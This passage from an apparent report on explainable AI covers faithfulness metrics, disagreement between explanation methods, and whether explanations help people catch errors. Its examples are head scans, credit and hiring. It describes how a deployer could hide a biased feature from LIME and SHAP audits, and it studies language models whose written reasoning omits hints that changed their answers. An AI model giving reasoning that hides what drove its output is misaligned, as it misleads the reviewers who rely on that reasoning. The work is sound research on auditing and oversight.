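| Insertion | Area under the score curve as the top-ranked inputs are added first | High |
| Sensitivity | Largest distance between *φ*(*x′*) and *φ*(*x*) for any *x′* within a small distance of *x* | Low |
| Sparsity | Number of non-zero entries in *φ*(*x*) | Low |
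| Parameter randomisation | Similarity of *φ*(*x*) before and after replacing the model's learned weights with random ones | Low |

Surrogate error measures how closely a simple formula like LIME's, called the surrogate, matches the model's scores on altered copies of a case. It is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of scores, with more weight given to copies close to the original. Suppose the model scores three copies at 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, the surrogate gives 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The error is 0.0025 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.005. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) explains that LIME looks for a formula with both low error and few non-zero coefficients. LIME may therefore omit a minor factor to keep the explanation short.

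Deletion and insertion curves test a heat map's whole ranking of pixels. Suppose software removes a quarter of a scan's pixels at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and the model's score goes from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The area under this deletion curve is about 0.28. If removing pixels in random order gives 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the area is 0.55. The smaller area under the first curve indicates that the pixels the heat map ranks highest affect the score more than randomly chosen pixels do. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes the score rise early.

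Low sensitivity is desirable, but it is easy to get with a bad explanation. For example, software that always highlighted the centre of the scan would be perfectly stable. If a tiny change to the scan makes the model's score jump, a faithful explanation may have to change too. Stumpf and colleagues therefore compare explanations for similar cases that receive the same output.

The parameter-randomisation check can expose a heat map that has little to do with what the model learned. If the map barely changes when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers, it may only be tracing the outline of the skull. A related test randomises the training labels. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares a breast cancer classifier trained to 96% accuracy with another trained on random labels. In the paper's example,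 the two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, although the second classifier could not have learned anything about cancer.

### A highlighted region on a head scan

Suppose the hospital's system gives a scan a score of 0.90 for a bleed and highlights one region. The score drops to 0.30 when that region is masked, and to 0.85 when only that region is visible.

- Comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60
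- Sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

Masking the highlighted region removes most of the score, and the region alone almost reproduces it. If masking an equally large region elsewhere lowers the score only to 0.88, there is good evidence that the system's output depended on the highlighted region.

But the highlighted region may still contain no bleed. Suppose many of the training scans with bleeds came from patients who already had a drainage tube in the brain, and the model learned to recognise the tube. A later patient has an old tube and no bleeding. The system gives her scan 0.90 and highlights the tube, and the two masking tests give 0.30 and 0.85 as before. The explanation is faithful because the model did rely on the tube, but the flag is still false. All three scores come from the same model, so comparing them cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

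Masking can also distort the test. The model learned from complete scans and has probably never processed a head with a black rectangle in it. Some of the drop to 0.30 may be a reaction to the rectangle. An expert who filled the region differently might get these results, which are again invented:

| Fill | Score | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Blurred copy of the region | 0.55 | 0.35 |
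| Tissue copied from the other side of the brain | 0.75 | 0.15 |

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a 2026 benchmark on detecting floods in radar images, notes that the choice of reference can strongly shape an explanation. Each choice is defensible, and an expert witness could pick the one that suits her client.

One remedy is to remove the supposedly important features from all the training data and retrain the model. If its accuracy falls sharply, the features mattered. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often need explanations for models they cannot access. Retraining also produces a different model from the one the hospital used.

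Comprehensiveness can be too low as well as too high. If the bleed is visible on two neighbouring slices of the scan and the expert masks only one, the model's score may stay at 0.88 even though the model used both slices.

These tests are least useful for the patient whose bleed the system missed. If her scan scored 0.08, masking any region can lower the score by at most 0.08, so comprehensiveness cannot reach 0.60. Her expert would have to look for changes that *raise* the score, such as digitally enlarging the bleed.

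### Methods that disagree about the same case

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods, and 21 said they often saw methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and the researchers turned these concerns into metrics. If one method's top three features are income, age and debt, and another's are income, debt and postcode, two of the three features match (feature agreement of 0.67) but only income has the same rank (rank agreement of 0.33).

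They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets. The results varied widely:

- For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.
- For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants.
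- For photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship).
- For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to data scientists and researchers. In 86% of responses, participants settled the conflict by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

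Sarpong and Commey's survey suggests that much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Each method makes its own assumptions about what a missing feature means and what to compare the case with, so it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct. For example, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in income, while SHAP compares the applicant's income with other people's, and both can be right. This does little to help an applicant who is told only that income was the main reason, and not which comparison the bank made.

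Newer work tries to find or create agreement between explanation methods. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement partly to interactions between features and looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a goal of model training. But methods that agree can still all be wrong, a risk noted in the flood benchmark, so a company could not prove an explanation faithful just by showing that LIME and SHAP named the same feature.

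Changing the model can also change the explanation, even if the decisions stay the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP rankings for models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. In Thackshanaramana's example, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions are the main factor for one and age for the other.

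This single-author preprint compares final classifications, so the models' underlying scores may have differed. The result also does not show that the explanations were unfaithful, because one model may really have relied on convictions and the other on age. The defendant could receive a faithful account of the model the court used and still learn little about whether or why he was dangerous.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

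People often use a feature's attribution to predict what would happen if that feature changed. If income has an attribution of zero, for example, they conclude that changing income would make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unreliable for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose applicants are equally divided among four incomes:

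| Income | Risk score |
|---|---|
| €20,000 | 0.70 |
| €30,000 | 0.40 |
| €40,000 | 0.30 |
| €50,000 | 0.20 |

The average risk score is 0.40. An applicant who earns €30,000 also scores 0.40, so her SHAP value for income is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. The zero means that her income gives her an average score. She would be wrong to conclude that income does not matter, because earning €10,000 more would cut her score to 0.30.

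The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution value and any model behaviour near the applicant's case, a moderately flexible model class, such as ordinary neural networks, contains a model with both.

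Suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether more income would raise or lower the score. In statistical terms, the sensitivity of this judgement is the rate at which it recognises one kind of model, and its specificity is the rate for the other kind, taking the worst case for each. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So if the applicant recognises 80% of the models in which more income lowers the risk, she may recognise 20% or fewer of those in which it raises the risk, which is no better than guessing.

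Worst cases may be rare among the models that banks and hospitals train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks for each dataset. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

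Later work has extended the theory. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. By that standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. They also derive conditions that make explanations informative. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result for much simpler functions with correlated features, and a positive result for attributions to groups of features. This is some reason to explain scans by region rather than by pixel.

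Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question about the model and running it repeatedly to find the answer. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small reaction to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. If each run took a tenth of a second (an invented figure), the test would take about half an hour. An expert witness would have time for this, but a radiologist with 200 scans to read would not.

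### Hiding a biased feature

The attributions discussed so far were unintentionally misleading. Slack and colleagues showed how a company could deliberately make LIME and SHAP produce false explanations. Both methods rely on altered copies of a case, which often look unlike real data. For example, a copy might describe a 20-year-old who has served 15 years in prison. A company can train software to recognise such records and use a different model for them.

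Slack and colleagues used a version of the COMPAS dataset covering 6,172 defendants to build a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone. They combined it with a harmless model that used an invented feature unrelated to race, and a detector that separated real records from altered ones. The detector sent real defendants' records to the racist classifier, while most of the altered records that LIME and SHAP used to test the system went to the harmless model.

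| Dataset | Feature the classifier really used | LIME named the harmless feature first | SHAP named the harmless feature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% of cases | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

In one example, the LIME weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the harmless feature's weight went from 0 to 0.42. The version built to deceive LIME made the same predictions as the biased classifier for every real case in the test data. The version built to deceive SHAP matched it in only 75% to 91% of cases, so hiding the bias from SHAP also removed some of the discrimination.

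The attack has limits. A version built for LIME did not work against SHAP, and anyone who can read the source code may find the second model. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence. The experiments used tables of personal data, so they apply more directly to the system that ranked April than to head scans. But heat maps can be manipulated too. Slack and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and others, who rearranged heat maps at will by changing images in ways people cannot see.

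If April's employer showed her a LIME explanation without race or postcode in it, she could not conclude that the system had ignored them. A better check would be to change the postcode on many realistic applications and compare the rankings. This also requires care, because an implausible combination of college and postcode could make a system designed to fool LIME switch to unbiased rankings.

### When an interested party chooses the explanation

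Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can get an explanation it likes by choosing among honest ones, without using a hidden model. The company picks the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and often the reference data. As in the earlier credit example, changing the comparison group can change the main reason given for the same refusal.

Counterfactuals allow even more choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every applicant in a standard dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. A bank could therefore tell an applicant that a larger deposit would have helped and leave out a change that might suggest discrimination. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that reversed a tree-based model's decision also reversed the same decision by a logistic regression.

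Bordt and colleagues consider this freedom dangerous only in adversarial contexts, where the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. They consider explanations useful in cooperative contexts, such as debugging a model, and count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree". That is reasonable while the radiologist is reading the scan, since she and the company both want to find the bleed. It stops being reasonable when the patient sues, because the company would then prefer an explanation that points to a blurred scan or to something the radiologist should have seen.

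They conclude that an outside examiner should test the system directly. To check whether the company's explanations match the system's decisions, she has to be able to run the system herself, and then she no longer needs the explanations. They acknowledge that the objection that her tests resemble explanation methods is partly right, but they think it matters more that she designs the tests.

Checking a company's explanations from the outside can also take a lot of work. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor or group of users that collects decisions and explanations and checks whether they are consistent. When cases have many features, this check may require an extremely large number of decisions and explanations. If each explanation covers only a tiny neighbourhood of similar cases, the auditor will rarely find two cases in the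 same neighbourhood to compare, and a patient with only one scan and one heat map cannot make the comparison.

Models simple enough to read avoid much of this, since anyone with the points table can recalculate the score. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this with a provider who wanted to mislead. The provider would still choose which simple model to build.

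### Whether a language model's reasoning mentions what changed its answer

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is easier to read than a heat map, which makes it attractive to reviewers. The usual test of its faithfulness is to add a hint to a question, such as "I think the answer is B", and see whether the answer changes. If it does, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Suppose a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning mentions it in 60 of those 200. The acknowledgement rate is 30%, and in the other 140 cases the reasoning omits something that changed the answer.

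Early results were discouraging. As *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could write plausible justifications for answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. When Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, models could still reach the right answer. An answer that stays the same when the reasoning is removed probably did not depend on it.

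Newer systems are trained to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews tests of these reasoning models. In one test, three of them (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than comparable models without such training. But that test used exam questions, and its hints were only about the user's own opinion. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

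If that pattern holds elsewhere, a model that scores high on one kind of hint may not score high on another. Clinical advice often contains helpful cues, such as the referring doctor's suspicion, and these may be the ones an explanation leaves out. However, DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Planted hints are somewhat artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models generally did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

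A language model might draft a radiology report from a scan and a referral letter that mentions a suspected migraine. The draft reports no bleed and cites only the image. An expert could test whether the migraine sentence affected that finding by running the case 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it, because the model's answers vary from run to run. If the model reports no bleed in 16 of the runs with the sentence and 3 of the runs without it, the sentence affected the finding but was left out of the written reasoning, so the radiologist could not have learned of its effect by reading the draft.

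In the report by Stumpf and colleagues, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defends a different use of such text. He treats an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, whether or not it describes how the model reached that conclusion. A radiologist can check whether the scan shows what the draft describes, and a sound argument is useful to her wherever it came from. It could also support her defence if she followed the advice. But a claim against the company may depend on what the software did, and the argument would not be evidence of that.

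*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes making models interpretable during training. Ordinary training rewards a model only for its predictions, so nothing guarantees that a later explanation will match how it makes them. Until hospitals can buy language models built to be interpretable, repeated runs with one thing changed are more reliable evidence than a model's explanations.

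### What a faithfulness score is worth in a dispute

Suppose the radiologist followed the flag on the scan with a score of 0.90, the patient had an unnecessary operation, and each side hires an expert. An average from the company's brochure will not help the experts much, because a mean comprehensiveness of 0.60 could come from 750 scans at 0.80 and 250 at zero, and this patient's scan may be one of the 250. They need her scan, the same version of the software and the explanation that the radiologist saw.

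They could agree in advance on several ways of filling the region and on comparison regions of equal size. If the score barely changes with any fill, and showing the region alone does not reproduce it, the highlighted patch probably did not show what the model used. The radiologist could then argue that the display misled her, and the patient would have useful evidence against the company. If the score falls sharply with every fill, and masking the comparison regions makes no difference, the company can fairly claim that the patch showed what the model used. Results like those in the table of fills, from 0.60 down to 0.15, would not settle the question, and a court should be wary of an expert who reports only one of them.

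These numbers are the same whether the radiologist recognises a drainage tube under the patch or mistakes it for blood and calls a surgeon. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring users' understanding of an explanation directly, for example by asking them to predict what the system will do. Another radiologist would still have to judge whether this one should have recognised the tube.

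## Testing whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation protects patients only if it leads the radiologist to overrule the system when the system is wrong. Researchers test this by asking people to decide cases with known answers, using AI advice that is sometimes wrong. They compare people who receive explanations with those who do not.

### How to measure reliance

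In the most informative experiments, participants answer each question alone, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a participant who agrees with the advice relied on it or would have given the same answer anyway. The same problem arises with the bank that rejects almost everyone with a low score.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the system's output. A high rate is good only if the system is usually right. For numerical estimates, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, use the weight of advice:

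weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose someone values an apartment at $800,000, sees a model's estimate of $1.2 million, and settles on $1 million. She moved $200,000 across a gap of $400,000, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had adopted its price. Like the agreement rate, the weight measures how much she relied on the advice, not whether she should have.

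Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her answer when she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a radiologist and the bleed detector initially disagree about 100 scans. Each scan either shows a bleed or does not, so exactly one of them is right about each scan. The detector is right on 70 scans and the radiologist on the other 30.

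| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| System right (70 scans): she switches | 49 (70%) | 60 (86%) |
| System wrong (30 scans): she keeps her answer | 12 (40%) | 8 (27%) |
| Right final decisions | 61 | 68 |
| Wrong because she rejected right advice | 21 | 10 |
| Wrong because she followed wrong advice | 18 | 22 |

Explanations raise the radiologist's accuracy from 61% to 68%, but a hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss that she also follows wrong advice more often. Without explanations, she follows right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. With them, the figures are 86% and 73%, so the gap grows only from 10 points to 13. She has mostly become more willing to follow any advice. She would have done slightly better, with 70 right decisions, by adopting the system's answer every time.

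This matters when a patient sues over one of the system's errors. In this example, the radiologist catches fewer such errors with explanations than without them, although the explanations were supposed to help. In all 22 cases where she follows wrong advice, her own first answer was correct.

The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the system is right. If she switched and kept her own answer at the same rates, but the system was right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements, she would make 52 right decisions without explanations and 50 with them. A detector whose flags are mostly false could easily be right that rarely.

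Schemmer and colleagues' rates leave out cases in which the person and the system were both wrong from the start, as with the patient whose bleed neither noticed. Asking for a first answer may also make people more careful than they would be at work, where the flag may already be on the screen when they open the scan. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, notes that little research has yet examined whether they are valid across different fields. Researchers also disagree on names, so someone who sticks to her own wrong answer shows under-reliance, incorrect self-reliance or detrimental self-reliance, depending on the paper.

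Real experiments have produced the trade-off in the table. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw similar past cases as an explanation switched to right advice more often than those who saw the features that influenced the system. But they resisted wrong advice less often than those who saw no explanation. Both effect sizes are very uncertain, with confidence intervals from about 0% to 33% for the gain and from 1% to 25% for the loss.

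### Clear models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, the model's predictions were essentially the same for everyone. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see how much each feature added to the price.

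In the first experiment, people who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, although it was more accurate than they were. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see this figure corrected the price less than people who could not.

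That result is a problem for Buijsman, who dismissed many failed experiments because the participants could not predict what the software would do. Participants with the clear two-feature model could predict its output better than anyone else, but there is no sign that this helped them catch the mistake.

The likely cause was information overload. When the researchers added a note saying the apartment was unusual, the clear model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. People with a clear model also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they priced every apartment before learning there would be a model. By analogy, a note that the patient moved during the scan might help a radiologist more than a detailed account of how the software works.

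In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, so that people could not do better just by agreeing with the AI. About 100 people per group judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the LSAT questions correctly. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words. For the LSAT, they were short arguments written by a human.

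In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people working alone on beer reviews were right 82% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and was 88% when the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. When the AI was wrong about a beer review or an LSAT question, people did worse if they saw an explanation of its answer than if they saw only the answer and confidence score. The researchers also showed people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with doubtful advice, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

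Cau and Spano found something similar in two studies on loan approvals and job candidates, the kinds of decision that affected OQ and April. The AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of people's performance, ahead of the type of explanation they saw. This matters for hospitals because a well-calibrated confidence score usually costs less to provide than an explanation.

An explanation can also have opposite effects at once. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, people classified prices with AI help. Explanations directly reduced how often consulting the AI did harm. But they also made people see the AI as more competent and assign it more of the responsibility, which increased the harm. If that holds for doctors, explanations could make them feel less responsible while a court, following Wei and colleagues, holds them more responsible.

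### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features meant to make people think about an AI's explanations instead of accepting them without thought. They analysed results from 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some displays showed its advice and explanation immediately. The forcing displays made people decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

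| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but on the meals the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was the same as with immediate advice, so people must have done worse with forcing when the AI was right. The figures imply that they chose the right ingredient for those meals about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

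The experiment cannot show that explanations caused the 8%, because all the advice came with an explanation. It does show how little people checked the explanations. The display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and whenever the AI was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed this.

A hospital also can't rely on its doctors' preferences to judge a display. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the more people trusted a display and wanted to use it, the worse they tended to perform. Some of the medical evidence for explanations consists of such opinions, including a survey in which 97 clinicians rated one kind of heat map highly for understandability and trust.

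More recent work has found the same trade-off. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje and colleagues, 2026), people judged faces with AI advice. Delaying the advice and showing it only in some cases reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes cognitive forcing in general as reducing over-reliance but increasing under-reliance. For a radiologist, that would mean fewer lawsuits over the system's errors but more over correct alerts she dismissed.

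### Clinicians with a biased model

Most of these participants were online workers with little at stake. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest x-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw advice from a standard AI model in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others. One biased model treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also received heat maps as explanations.

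The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps seem to have recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so a modest benefit is possible, but heat maps of this kind are unlikely to recover most of the lost points.

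According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations made the problem visible by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This closely resembles the invented case of the drainage tube.

A patient's lawyer could present such a heat map as a warning that the doctor ignored. The doctor could reply that the heat maps did not significantly help the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, which is relevant to what a court should expect of a competent professional. This reply has limits because those clinicians were answering a survey and most were not radiologists.

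A smaller study is more similar to the head-scan system. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad heat map was added to the prediction. Only the improvement from the AI's prediction was significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

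*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and lowered it in two. Wrong advice had a much more consistent effect, lowering performance in nine of ten studies.

### What the averages show

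Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given AI advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an invented but plausible figure), this is a gain of about one point. People given advice with explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, or about five points, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

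Even the one-point gain may be too generous, because weaker studies reported larger effects.

| Risk of bias in the study | Gain from adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. Haag also found no significant differences between explanations based on feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples.

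The meta-analysis measures accuracy, so it cannot show whether explanations made people better at resisting wrong advice. Accuracy can rise while resistance falls, as the invented table illustrates. Haag also left out studies in which people received explanations only after a task, to help them learn for the next one. Explanations might help radiologists more in training than when reading an individual scan.

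These averages would do little to help a patient who sues her hospital for buying a system without explanations. A gain of about one in a hundred decisions is far too small to prove that the lack of explanations caused her harm, so she would need evidence about the particular explanation and kind of error.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23. These losses came mainly in decision tasks and where AI alone outperformed people alone. Giving people explanations made no significant difference.

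This result is a reason to doubt that a human reviewer is a reliable safety net, since people in these experiments often overruled good advice or failed to overrule bad advice. It does not show that hospitals should remove the radiologist, because participants in Bansal and colleagues' study did better with the AI than either did alone, and an average over many tasks is weak evidence about a rare error that an expert would recognise at once.

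### Written explanations from language models

Language models can now generate arguments for a recommendation in ordinary prose, which might help people follow the reasoning or might simply persuade them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people accepted plausible-sounding explanations without closely checking whether they were accurate or logical. It proposes giving people supporting explanations only when their trust in the AI is low, so that they stop rejecting good advice without becoming too trusting overall.

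Two experiments from 2026 suggest that persuasion is a large part of the effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were and found no meaningful gain in average accuracy. When the explanations were more persuasive, people relied more on the AI's predictions, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. They also took longer to decide, which would matter to a radiologist with 200 scans to read.

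*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which the AI's advice drew on more than one type of data. Some participants received one combined recommendation, and others received the parts separately. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions about the advice by 2.1 percentage points when it was combined and 3.8 points when it was separate. But when the advice was wrong, people overruled it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow advice more often, with no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

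An experiment with LSAT questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives much better news for explanations.

| What people saw | Right answers | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
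| Prediction and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, unlike the explanations in most other experiments. The figures in the table imply that the AI answered about 60% of the questions correctly, so people who had these explanations were more accurate than the AI. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

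It is unclear why these explanations worked when Bansal and colleagues' short arguments for the same kind of question did not. Readers may notice flaws in an argument for a wrong answer more easily when it is spelled out. The different baselines may also explain the results, since Bansal and colleagues' comparison group already had a confidence score and was doing well. In any case, an LSAT question, unlike a job application, contains everything a reader needs to work out the answer.

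Sources may help people catch errors more than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations from a language model increased people's reliance on it, while links to sources helped people reject its wrong answers. Both made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more reported greater reliance on the AI, and people who used the underlying evidence more reported less. The correlations were small, and sceptical people may simply be more likely to look up the evidence.

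### When the answer is cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a possible reason for this pattern. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer, so knowing how the AI reached that answer is not enough.

Their main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether an AI is right that there is a path to the exit. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. She catches the AI's mistakes quickly and has to solve only those mazes herself, so she can do better with its help than alone, even if it is less accurate than she is.

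By contrast, suppose an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review's last sentence says the film was terrible. The highlights may faithfully show what the AI relied on, but the reader can discover the error only by reading the whole review, which she would have had to do without the highlights anyway.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation made the answer easy to verify, people and AI together did better than either people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people and AI together did just as well without explanations. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so they may have classified some that way because they had worked.

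Experiments that vary how much effort checking takes are a better test. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five maze experiments with 731 participants. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. Paying people more for right answers also reduced it. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain, so over-reliance is partly a choice that an employer can influence.

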